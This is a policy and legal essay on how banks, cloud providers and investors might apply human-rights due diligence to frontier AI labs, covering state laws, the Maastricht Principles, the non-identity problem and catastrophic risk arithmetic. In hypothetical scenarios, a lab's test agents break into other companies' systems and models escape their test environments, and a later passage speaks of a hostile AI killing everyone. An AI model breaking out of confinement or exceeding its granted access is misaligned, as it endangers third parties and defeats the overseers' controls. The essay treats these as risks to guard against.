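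California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The strictest duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar design.

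Neither state requires investors, lenders or cloud providers to check the labs they fund or serve. A company that controls a lab may be covered through the affiliate rules, which combine the revenue of companies under common control. A minority investor is not covered. The laws still help financiers, who can read the published frameworks and ask why a lab departed from its own.

California came close to regulating the companies that host labs. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer able to train a model covered by the bill, ask about its business purpose, and be able to shut down its computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing mainly that it judged models by their size and cost and not by how people used them. The 2025 law left out the duties on cluster operators. Politics is a more likely reason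 for the omission than practical difficulty, since cloud companies already know which customers buy computing on that scale.

### One lab, three backers

Suppose it is autumn 2029 and the CSDDD applies. An American lab has borrowed from a large French bank. It trains its models on the servers of a US cloud provider, which also resells those models in Europe. A Californian venture fund owns a small stake in the lab. The lab's test agents have twice broken into other companies' systems, and the lab has missed its own deadline for preventing such break-ins.

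The CSDDD does not require the French bank to examine the lab as a borrower. The vigilance law might, depending on how courts rule and on whether France narrows the law to match the directive, as Omnibus I permits. If the bank also uses the lab's model in its own services, it has to examine the lab as a supplier. Ordinary liability law could be a greater threat to the bank if the agents cause serious harm. In October 2025 a New York jury ordered BNP Paribas to pay about $20 million to three Sudanese refugees for providing banking services to the government that had persecuted them. The bank said it would appeal.

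The cloud provider faces the strongest duty, because it resells the models and has more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. It should ask the lab for a plan to confine its agents, with deadlines and a way to measure progress. The lab can withhold trade secrets, but not information the provider needs to identify the harm. If the plan fails, the provider should suspend the activities concerned. But member states have to provide for a right to suspend only in contracts governed by their own laws, so a contract under Washington state law would need its own suspension clause.

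The provider might also satisfy the directive by no longer selling the lab's models in Europe, while still renting the lab the servers on which it trains its next model. If the provider does nothing, anyone can report it to a supervisory authority. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €500 billion, the maximum fine would be €15 billion.

None of these laws requires the venture fund to examine the lab. The CSDDD excludes the fund itself, and the fund's managers are very unlikely to earn the €1.5 billion in the EU that would bring them under the law. A 2023 California law requires venture firms to report demographic information about the founders they back. The state could also ask them whether they checked a frontier lab's safety plans before investing, but it has not done so.

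## Do future generations have rights that investors and suppliers must respect?

Due-diligence laws are mainly meant to protect living people, such as workers, neighbours and customers. An AI catastrophe could also harm people born long afterwards, or prevent anyone from being born. If future people have rights, a bank that assesses a frontier lab may have to consider those rights too. Human-rights experts published a detailed case for such rights in 2023, but governments have not adopted it. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can have a right against a choice that caused them to exist.

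### The Maastricht Principles

*Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) sets out 36 principles on what states, companies and others owe to people who do not yet exist. Sandra Liebenberg, a South African law professor, chaired the seven drafters. According to Suárez Franco and Liebenberg, work began in 2017 and ended at an expert seminar in February 2023.

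The text lists 58 endorsers, including the drafters themselves. They include Navi Pillay, who ran OHCHR from 2008 to 2014, and two people who have served on the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. All signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit any government or UN body. Maastricht University now counts more than 75 endorsements.

The Maastricht Principles are not a treaty. *Future generations litigation and transformative changes in environmental governance*, a scholarly article, calls them "non-binding but expert-drawn". The UNGPs are not binding either, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them. The Maastricht Principles have no comparable backing from governments. The drafters said they were partly clarifying existing law and partly developing it, so a court could accept some principles and reject others.

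Principle 1 defines future generations as those "that do not yet exist but will exist". They include individuals, groups and peoples, but not children already alive, whom Principle 7 covers separately.

### Technology, precaution and companies

| Principle | Who has the duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6(e) | States and other duty-bearers | Giving future lives less value than present ones |
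| 9 | States, though the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead | Precaution against harm to future generations |
| 17(m) | States | Developing or using AI systems that threaten future generations' rights |
| 17(n) and (o) | States | Weapons of mass destruction, and hazardous waste that the generation producing it cannot safely dispose of |
| 19(f) | States | Failing to regulate, or where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk |
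| 25 | Companies and other non-state actors | Causing or contributing to harm, and due diligence |

In *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2025), Basson, Liebenberg and other drafters of the principles warn that some forms of AI development may seriously threaten "human existence". Most of their discussion of AI concerns discrimination, unemployment and the need for international rules. They also argue that the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI implies a duty to assess foreseeable effects on future generations, although the treaty does not mention them.

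Principle 9 requires states to act when they have reasonable grounds for concern, even if scientists are uncertain. Precaution should be strongest when an activity threatens irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life. Whoever proposes the activity must justify it, and the burden grows with the "scale, scope, and irremediability" of the threat, the same three factors that determine severity under the UNGPs. Basson and colleagues say this rule also applies outside the environment. If governments accepted that, it would fill a gap in the OECD Guidelines, whose rule on scientific uncertainty covers only environmental damage.

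Under Principle 25, companies should publicly commit to respecting future generations' rights and carry out due diligence across their business relationships. A bank would therefore have to look for risks to future people in its dealings with a lab. But the principle mentions only causing and contributing to harm, not direct linkage, which is where most lenders and shareholders would probably fall. It gives less guidance than the UNGPs on what a bank should do about risks it is only linked to.

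Basson and colleagues argue that companies must treat the duty to respect future generations' rights as legally binding, because states must ensure that companies respect those rights. This goes further than the UNGPs, and the argument is weak, since a state's duty to regulate companies does not bind a company until the state regulates it. In one case they cite, a company dumped toxic waste around Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, killing at least 17 people. Even there, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held the state responsible for the violations, though it said that companies share responsibility for human rights. One judge dissented because he wanted the company to answer for the violations directly.

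### The UN declaration

Governments promised in the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) to safeguard future generations' "needs and interests", but they did not say that future generations have rights.

Negotiators also weakened the declaration's wording. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), from March, referred to "our obligations to future generations". The phrase remained in the *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), but they replaced "obligations" with "pledge" in the *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), and "pledge" stayed in the final text.

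The declaration gives companies no duties. Governments describe the private sector as a partner that can share good practice and ideas, and they encourage private entities to help return cultural property to its country of origin. They only took note of a proposal to appoint a UN envoy for future generations. They will review progress during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. The text mentions the risks of new technologies in general terms but does not mention AI or human extinction. The omission of AI matters less because the same summit adopted a Global Digital Compact that covers AI and calls for human-rights due diligence on digital technologies.

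Law professor Caroline Foster has suggested a position between a promise and a right. In the University of Auckland's *Due Regard for Future Generations*, she asks whether international law already requires "due regard" for future generations in a way that lawyers have not fully recognised. A bank could follow a similar rule by recording how a loan might affect people in the distant future and giving reasons for its decision. The bank would not have to decide whether those people have rights, but the rule would also let it consider them only briefly and lend anyway.

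### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the main difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and called it the non-identity problem. Applied to an AI lab, it runs as follows:

1. A right seems to need a holder, someone whose right it is.
2. Who exists depends on when people conceive. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child.
3. A major event changes whom people meet and when they have children. After several generations, everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed.
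4. Suppose a lab recklessly releases a model in 2027, and the damage leaves the world much poorer in 2150. If the lab had been careful, the people living in 2150 would never have been born.
5. If their lives are still worth living, the release did not make them worse off than they would have been. On a common understanding of harm, it harmed none of them.

Parfit's non-identity argument affects due diligence because the UN's guide to interpreting the UNGPs says an adverse impact occurs when an action "removes or reduces" a person's ability to enjoy a right. If the person would otherwise never have existed, the lab has not reduced that ability. Parfit still thought that a choice could be wrong because it led to worse lives, even if it was worse for nobody in particular.

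### Can future people have rights anyway?

One answer is that people acquire rights when they come to exist. If a company buries waste in drums that leak a century later, the people whom the leak poisons will have a right to life and health, although they had no rights when the company buried the drums. This view explains how an act today can violate a right later, but it does not solve the non-identity problem if harm still means making someone worse off.

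A right can also be understood as a minimum standard. On this view, a person poisoned in 2150 has suffered a violation because she has fallen below the standard, whatever would have happened otherwise. Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive might waive the right. The objection is weaker for severe harm, because people who are glad to exist can still object to being poisoned, and nobody can ask them for a waiver beforehand. The UN guide's definition of an adverse impact could fit this view if "reduces" meant "reduces below what the right guarantees".

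The Maastricht drafters base their argument mainly on groups. Basson and colleagues cite Parfit, but reply that people can owe duties to a class of future people, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180, without knowing who will belong to it. A city, an Indigenous people or humanity can persist while its members change, so a lab could leave Mumbai's future residents worse off as a group even if no individual resident could claim to be worse off. This argument is difficult to apply in human-rights law, which mostly protects individuals but recognises some rights of peoples.

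Under Principle 29, future people can also be victims if they face a "substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk" of a violation. No international human-rights body seems to have accepted a claim on that basis alone. In 1982 the UN Human Rights Committee considered a complaint about toxic waste in Port Hope, Canada, which a resident had brought partly on behalf of future generations. The Committee did not decide whether she could represent them, and rejected the complaint because she had not used the Canadian courts first.

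The rights of children already born avoid the philosophical problem because those children exist. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, so their rights cover most of the period that a bank could plausibly consider. International bodies have already considered lifetime harm in climate cases. The UNGPs protect these children without the Maastricht text, but they do not protect people born after 2100 or account for what is lost if nobody is born.

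### Extinction

Extinction is harder to fit into human rights than a catastrophe with survivors. Principle 1 defines future generations as people who *will* exist. If a catastrophe left ten million survivors, their descendants could have rights against those who caused it. Extinction would leave no descendants, and so no future generations in that sense, which means it would violate fewer future people's rights despite being the worse outcome.

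Human extinction would harm people who are already alive. Killing everyone would violate the right to life of more than eight billion people. If a disease made everyone infertile instead, living people would lose the ability to found a family, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects. Rights do not cover the loss of all the people who might have lived. Parfit thought that this loss would make the death of everyone far worse than the death of 99% of humanity. Others think it is not wrong to fail to bring happy people into existence.

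Principle 8 makes each generation a trustee of the Earth, which offers another basis for a duty. In many legal systems, the trustees of a charity can breach their duties even if no one has a personal claim to its money. A duty to keep humanity going could work the same way, with a public authority enforcing it. But such a duty would not give anyone a right, so it would have to enter due diligence through new law or a company's own policy. Another difficulty is that Principle 8 concerns natural and cultural heritage, whereas a hostile AI system might kill everyone and leave the Earth habitable. Basson and colleagues list threats to human existence among the dangers of AI, but do not explain there who would hold the right.

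### Stephen Humphreys's objection

Some lawyers think that talking about future generations does harm even if the philosophical problems have answers. In *Against future generations* (*European Journal of International Law*), Humphreys examines how climate debate uses ideas of sacrifice, legacy and future scenarios. He concludes that appealing to future generations "obfuscates" by blurring important boundaries.

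Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla replied in the same journal with *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), which draws on Indigenous law and environmental case law to argue that the global debate is broader and more nuanced than Humphreys suggests. Wewerinke-Singh also helped draft the Maastricht Principles. Peter Lawrence wrote a separate reply, and Humphreys answered both in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

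Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, makes the related criticism that international environmental law counts only some humans as future generations and ignores other species. The Maastricht drafters tried to address both points. Principle 7 requires states to remedy present injustice so that they do not pass it on, and Principle 4 calls for an interpretation consistent with the rights of nature.

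The objection is relevant to AI because a lab could excuse present harms, such as underpaying data workers or a data centre's heavy water use, by saying that its models will benefit billions of people not yet born. The Maastricht text does not support that defence, since restrictions for the sake of future people must not nullify the rights of the living. But a bank that focused all its due diligence on the year 2150 could still neglect the lab's workers, who can complain now.

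### What would change for a bank?

A bank that adopted the Maastricht Principles would gain most where an AI harm lasts but people survive it.

| Possible result of a lab's model | Whose rights are at stake | What the Maastricht text adds |
|---|---|---|
| A government builds a surveillance system that its successors keep | People alive now and those born under it | People born later count towards the number affected |
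| An engineered disease keeps returning for generations | Present and future victims | Later victims count in full |
| Most people die, and the survivors live in poverty | The dead, the survivors and their descendants | The descendants' losses count as well as the deaths |
| Everyone dies | Everyone alive | Almost nothing |

Suppose the surveillance system operates for a century in a country of 50 million people where 600,000 people are born each year. The harm would affect the 50 million people alive at the start and the 60 million born later, or 110 million in total. Banks normally discount future money, but if a bank discounted those births at 5% a year, they would count as only about 12 million people, and the total would fall to 62 million. Principle 6(e) rules out discounting future lives in this way.

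The larger number might not change the bank's priorities, because a harm to 50 million people would already be near the top of its list. Counting future people makes more difference when a harm affects few people at first but is hard to reverse. Publishing a model's weights is an example, because the lab cannot recall them if someone later discovers a dangerous use.

Under Principle 9, the bank could also require the lab to show that a release is safe enough, instead of looking for evidence itself that the model is dangerous. Taken literally, this requirement might stop frontier development, since Anthropic tells investors that it cannot guarantee it will judge its models' safety correctly. It could also delay medicines that future people would need. A more workable version would require stronger evidence when the threat is greater, as Principle 9 does. The bank could ask for ordinary test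 results before a release that the lab can withdraw, and for much stronger evidence before the lab publishes weights or gives a system control of infrastructure.

Basson and colleagues also expect companies to consult representatives of future generations. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, but the related law places duties only on public bodies. A bank could ask an outside expert to argue against a loan from the point of view of people born after it matures. The expert could not know what those people want, and might be reluctant to offend the bank paying the fee.

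The Maastricht Principles do not bind commercial banks. Principle 26 explicitly covers financing, but only by intergovernmental institutions such as the World Bank. The main duties fall on states, so they are more relevant to state-owned investors. Under Principle 16, states must not contribute to a substantial and foreseeable risk to future generations' rights, so a government that accepted the Principles would have to apply that test before its own fund bought shares in a frontier lab.

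## Can human-rights due diligence handle a risk that falls on everyone at once?

People alive today, unlike future generations, have firmly established rights, but a danger that threatens all of them at once still fits awkwardly into due diligence. The UNGPs grew out of cases such as polluted rivers, seized land and unsafe factories, where a company can usually find out who might suffer, ask them what they fear, improve conditions year by year, and compensate them if something goes wrong. Each step is much harder for an AI catastrophe.

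### Who counts as a victim?

Human-rights complaints usually start with particular people, such as the 681 Cambodian families who complained about ANZ. An AI catastrophe would have particular victims too, but nobody could identify them beforehand because everyone faces roughly the same danger.

The European Court of Human Rights faced the same difficulty with climate change in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the leading judgment on the issue. Four older women, and an association of more than 2,000 women with an average age of 73, argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy endangered their lives and health. The court accepted that climate change may directly affect everyone to some degree. This left it with a dilemma, because letting anyone sue would have judges making general climate policy, while letting hardly anyone sue might keep even obvious government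 failures out of court.

The court therefore set a test for individuals that it called "especially high". An applicant must face intense exposure to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection because the measures to reduce the harm are inadequate or absent. None of the four women passed. The association only had to show that it was lawfully established, existed to defend the rights of affected people, and genuinely represented them. The court heard its complaint and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

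An AI case would be harder to bring than a climate case. The court's test favours people whom a danger affects more than others, as heat affects old people. The more evenly a danger spreads, the fewer people can complain about it, and a model that could kill anyone gives nobody a special claim. The court also let associations bring climate cases because of particular features of climate change, including a treaty in which governments call it a common concern of humankind. No comparable treaty exists for AI catastrophe. For harm entirely in the future, the court normally requires "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation will affect the applicant personally.

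However, the victim requirement for going to court doesn't limit which risks a company should look for. Due diligence begins before there are any victims, and severity depends partly on how many people a harm could reach, so a danger to everyone ranks higher than a narrower one. OHCHR told the court that individuals can be personally affected even when much of the population is affected too. NCPs don't need an identified victim either. The Norwegian NCP criticised the oil fund's lack of a strategy without deciding what had happened to any family in Odisha.

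The weakness is in enforcement. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, separates harm to individuals, harm to a group (the sum of its members' harms), and harm to an interest that all of society shares, such as the rule of law. She argues that European law relies mainly on individuals to challenge harmful AI, but that they often won't because they can't see how the system works, the harm to each of them may be too small to justify the cost, or they have consented to the practice in return for some personal gain.

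Smuha wrote about biased facial recognition and voter manipulation, but all three reasons also apply to frontier labs. The public cannot see a lab's internal test results. A person facing a tiny chance of death has little reason to hire a lawyer. Many people have accepted a chatbot's terms of service, but people who never use one share the risk. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade authority, Kommerskollegium, describes a similar gap in EU rules, which concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm.

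Smuha's solutions come from environmental law: mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and rights to information, participation and justice that do not depend on proof of individual harm. An investor could write the first two into a contract with a lab, but could not give the public a right to sue.

### Is a risk a harm if nothing happens?

Suppose a lab takes a reckless chance with a new model and no harm results. The lab still failed in its responsibility, because due diligence covers potential impacts too. But the UNGPs call for remedy only of actual impacts, so the lab seems to owe nobody a remedy once the danger has passed.

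A stricter view is that exposing people to serious danger wrongs them even if they never find out. If a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, he has wronged her even if the chamber is empty and she never wakes. But every driver also exposes pedestrians to a small risk, and few people think each journey violates the pedestrians' rights. The stricter view therefore needs a threshold for how much risk counts as a wrong.

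*General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 explanation of the right to life, comes close to this stricter view. The committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, says that states' duties extend to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. It cites the case of Rodger Chongwe, a Zambian opposition politician whom police shot and wounded. It also says that states must protect people from foreseeable threats from companies, and should plan for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks.

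The comment addresses states, but the UNGPs base companies' responsibilities on the same rights. If exposure to a foreseeable threat can violate the right to life, a company that creates the exposure may already have had an actual impact. The committee did not draw this conclusion, and Chongwe's case supports it only weakly, because a bullet fired at one man is very different from a small chance of death for everyone.

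Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 429/1990* (1993), 6,588 Dutch citizens claimed that their government had violated their right to life by agreeing to the deployment of nuclear cruise missiles. The committee rejected the complaint because it found that the citizens faced no actual or imminent violation. It also said, and repeated in a later case, that its complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about matters such as disarmament. When residents of French Polynesia complained about nuclear tests, France told the committee that purely hypothetical violations do not make people victims. That complaint also failed.

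Yet in General Comment 36 the committee calls even the threat to use weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life. In its view, governments have a human-rights duty to prevent mass danger, but it is not something that any citizen can litigate. Due diligence also aims at prevention, so it fits this approach better than a lawsuit does.

Courts sometimes act on exposure alone. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* contrasts the Swiss ruling with *Cannavacciuolo*, a 2025 case about illegal waste dumping near Naples, in which the European court found an imminent risk to life. The applicants did not have to prove that the pollution had made them ill, but they lived in an area known to be polluted. The court requires a threat to life to be "sufficiently ascertainable". An AI catastrophe would probably fail that test at present, although repeated escapes by more capable agents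 could change this.

### How could a company consult eight billion people?

Under Principle 18 of the UNGPs, companies should consult the people their business may affect. A mining company can hold meetings in the nearest villages, but neither an AI lab nor its bank can consult 8.2 billion people. Where direct consultation is impossible, the OECD accepts substitutes such as independent experts, human-rights defenders, trade unions and civil-society groups.

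Whether experts can stand in for the people affected depends on what the company needs to learn. Villagers know things that a mining company doesn't, such as which well the children drink from. Most people have no comparable knowledge of AI catastrophes, so biologists and AI evaluators can supply most of the facts. But experts have no special authority to say how much danger other people should accept in return for better medicine or higher incomes.

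Elected governments have a better claim to answer that question. But a lab based in the United States is subject to the laws of a country with about 4% of the world's population. Many other governments are not elected, and some own shares in the labs. The UN General Assembly represents almost everyone, but it gives Tuvalu and India one vote each, and most of its resolutions are not binding.

Citizens' assemblies are another possibility. Organisers choose members by lottery, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss the climate crisis, about one for every 80 million people. The small numbers matter less than they seem to, because a random sample of 1,000 people can estimate world opinion to within about three percentage points.

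The harder problem is authority, because no institution can consent on humanity's behalf, whereas an Indigenous people can give or refuse consent to a mine through its own institutions. If 60% of an assembly accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for the benefits of AI, the other 40% would represent more than three billion people who had not accepted it.

The UNGPs require companies to consult people, but not to hold a vote or get everyone's consent. Investors in several labs could pay an independent organisation to run an assembly, publish its recommendations and ask each lab to respond. The assembly should consider specific questions, such as whether labs must publish failed safety tests or which benefits would justify releasing a model's weights. It would have to meet before those decisions were made, and more than once, because the technology changes quickly.

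### Remedy and prevention

If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Even if most people survived, compensation would probably be far too small. The tribunal that considered damage from American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands awarded more than $2 billion, but the United States had provided a fund of only $150 million.

If no remedy would be possible after a catastrophe, it matters less whether a lender contributes to the harm or is only linked to it. Both must use their leverage beforehand, though a contributor must also change its own conduct. A lender that expects the catastrophe to destroy the courts has no reason to fear a lawsuit, so the prospect of liability will not make it more careful.

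Companies can still respond properly to near misses. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to investigate when potentially lethal force has seriously endangered someone's life, even if the person was unhurt. The rule is narrow, but investors could ask labs to adopt a wider one. After a model escaped its test environment, the lab would have to allow an outside investigation, publish the cause and stop similar tests until it had fixed the problem. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a partial example.

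Waiting for proof that harm is close can leave too little time to prevent it. OHCHR told the European court that when judges assess whether harm is imminent, they should consider how long an effective response takes, because a slowly growing risk may become irreparable. The same reasoning applies to a lab that would need months to improve its confinement but might need only weeks to train a more dangerous model.

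### What does a one per cent risk to everyone mean?

Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. Each person then has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in it, and the expected number of deaths is 82 million. The table compares this risk with three other dangers.

| Danger | Each person's chance of dying | Expected deaths | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster with a 1% chance of killing everyone | 1 in 100 | 82 million | Nobody dies |
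| A poison that gives each person a separate 1% chance of dying | 1 in 100 | 82 million | About 82 million people die |
| An attack that is certain to kill everyone in a country of 82 million | Certain for its residents, zero for everyone else | 82 million | 82 million people die |
| One disaster with a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone | 1 in a million | 8,200 | Nobody dies |

The first three dangers have the same expected total, but human-rights practice handles the attack most easily because its victims are identifiable. The poison would certainly have victims, though nobody could name them beforehand. The disaster probably wouldn't happen, leaving no victims, and the lab could then claim that its critics had been wrong. The absence of a disaster would be weak evidence for that claim, since an event with a 1% chance usually doesn't happen.

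Even considering only the risk to each individual, 1% is too high by the standards of other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that industry should impose on members of the public. A 1% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit.

Individual exposure is much less useful for assessing the danger in the last row. British regulators regard a 1 in a million annual risk to an individual as broadly acceptable, but when that risk falls on everyone, the expected toll is 8,200 deaths a year and the worst outcome is extinction. Individual risk doesn't reflect how many people a single accident could kill, which is one reason the regulators set a separate limit for large accidents. An accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. An investor should look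 at both the risk to each individual and the likelihood of a large accident.

### Disputed odds and gradual improvement

Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure. The earlier median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, fall on either side of it. Suppose an investor consults two experts about a lab's next model. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 20, the other at 1 in a million. The ordinary average is 2.5%, or 205 million expected deaths. The geometric mean, the square root of the two chances multiplied together, is about 1 in 4,500, or 1.8 million expected deaths. Both methods have reasonable arguments for them, but their results differ by a factor of more than 100.

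Disagreement is therefore a poor reason to ignore the danger. Even if the investor gives the optimist nine times as much weight as the pessimist, the weighted average is still 0.5%. The investor would have to be almost certain that the pessimist is wrong to treat the risk as negligible. But one alarming guess can determine the average, so the investor should check the evidence for each estimate before including it.

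Due diligence also allows companies to improve gradually. The OECD expects them to show progress against "outcome-oriented and time-bound targets". This makes sense for a factory with too many accidents, because each year's improvement spares some workers from injury. But suppose a lab starts with a 1% annual risk of killing everyone and halves it every year. The total risk over the decade is about 2%, and half of that comes from the first year, though by the tenth year the annual risk is only 0.002%. Without any improvement, the total would be 9.6%.

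So the improvement is valuable, but the starting level matters at least as much. Investors should set conditions that the lab must meet before it trains or releases a model, as well as targets for the following year. The standards allow for this. Under Principle 11 of the United Nations text, companies should "avoid infringing on the human rights of others", and the OECD tells developers to stop when severe harm is imminent. But a lab may not recognise that harm is imminent, and its funders are even less likely to.

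### Would this distract companies from present harms?

In March 2023 an open letter asked labs to pause large training runs. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Their objection is especially strong for due diligence because a bank's human-rights team is often small, and if it always puts the most severe possible harm first, it may never get to the others. A lab might also prefer questions about extinction to questions about what its contractors pay data workers.

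In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about it, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The study measured public opinion, not how a company divides its staff's time, so it doesn't settle whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns at banks.

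A bank that lends billions can usually afford to examine both catastrophic risks and working conditions. Some measures help with both, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring labs to report incidents. Others, such as better confinement of test agents, do nothing for an underpaid data worker, so a funder could reserve part of its due-diligence budget for harms that have already occurred.

### Should the benefits count?

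AI's benefits could be very large. About 62 million people die each year. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 6.2 million lives a year, and after about 13 years the total would equal the 82 million expected deaths in the one per cent example.

The UN's rule against offsetting harm in one area with benefits in another makes most sense when different people gain and lose, as when a dam supplies a city but floods farmers' land. An AI catastrophe would endanger almost everyone who stood to gain from AI, so weighing benefits against risks is more reasonable than usual. General Comment 36 also limits states' duty to protect life to measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens.

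A lab can often take longer over safety and deliver the same medicines later, so the choice is rarely between reckless AI and no AI. If a year's delay leads to 6.2 million more deaths, it is worthwhile when it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.08 percentage points. A year that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would save 41 million expected lives, more than six times the number lost to the delay. If the risk was only 1 in a million, a year's delay could not save more expected lives than it lost. This comparison also depends on the lab using the year to improve safety and not being overtaken by a more careless rival.

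### Are such risks a matter for governments?

Another objection is that no bank has the right to decide how much danger humanity should accept. General Comment 36 partly supports this view, because it tells governments to regulate companies whose activities foreseeably endanger lives at home or abroad. The European court worried that judges would end up making climate policy, and fund managers have even less authority to make policy on AI.

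Under the UNGPs, companies can't wait for governments to act. A bank also can't avoid taking a position, since lending to a lab helps the lab proceed. A bank that sets conditions on its own loan decides only what it will take part in, but if all the large cloud providers agreed on which labs could train models, they would exercise public power without public accountability. Funders therefore have a reason to support regulation, even if their own conditions are good.

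### What would licensing do better?

Nuclear power is the best-known industry in which governments require proof of safety in advance.

| | Human-rights due diligence | Nuclear-style licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Each company, for itself | A public regulator |
| Who has to provide evidence | Investors and suppliers ask for it, and the lab may refuse | The operator, before it can start |
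| What a careless operator can lose | Some of its funding or contracts | Its permission to operate |
| Whether rivals face the same rules | Only if their funders insist | Yes, within one country |
| Who pays for an accident | The parties or a court decide afterwards | Operators must arrange cover beforehand |
| Where it applies | Wherever the company does business | Within the regulator's territory |

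Licensing would solve some of the hardest problems above. In many countries the regulator answers to an elected government. It can act before there is an identified victim, and its rules apply whoever funds the lab, so a lab can't escape them by finding a more lenient funder. Licensing can also make operators pay for accidents in advance, but only up to a limit. American nuclear operators have to provide about $16 billion of cover for an accident, which would be a tiny fraction of the losses from a global catastrophe.

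Licensing would not end the dispute over probabilities. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but these estimates are uncertain. In 1975 a study for the American regulator put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. One accident doesn't refute the estimate. AI evaluators, however, have much less data than nuclear engineers. Early reactor licences relied less on probabilities than on physical requirements such as containment buildings, and an AI regulator could similarly require tested confinement, secure storage of weights and a reliable way to shut a model down.

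A nuclear licence covers a particular plant that inspectors can visit, whereas a thief can copy an AI model and run it in a country that requires no licence. International inspection would help with the largest training runs, which need a great deal of specialised equipment, but not with copies of models that already exist.

None of the American or European AI laws described earlier requires a lab to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. Until one does, a lender could reproduce the most useful feature of licensing by making its loan conditional on proof of safety, like the funding conditions described earlier. But the lab could end the condition by repaying the loan, whereas a reactor operator needs its licence for as long as the reactor runs.
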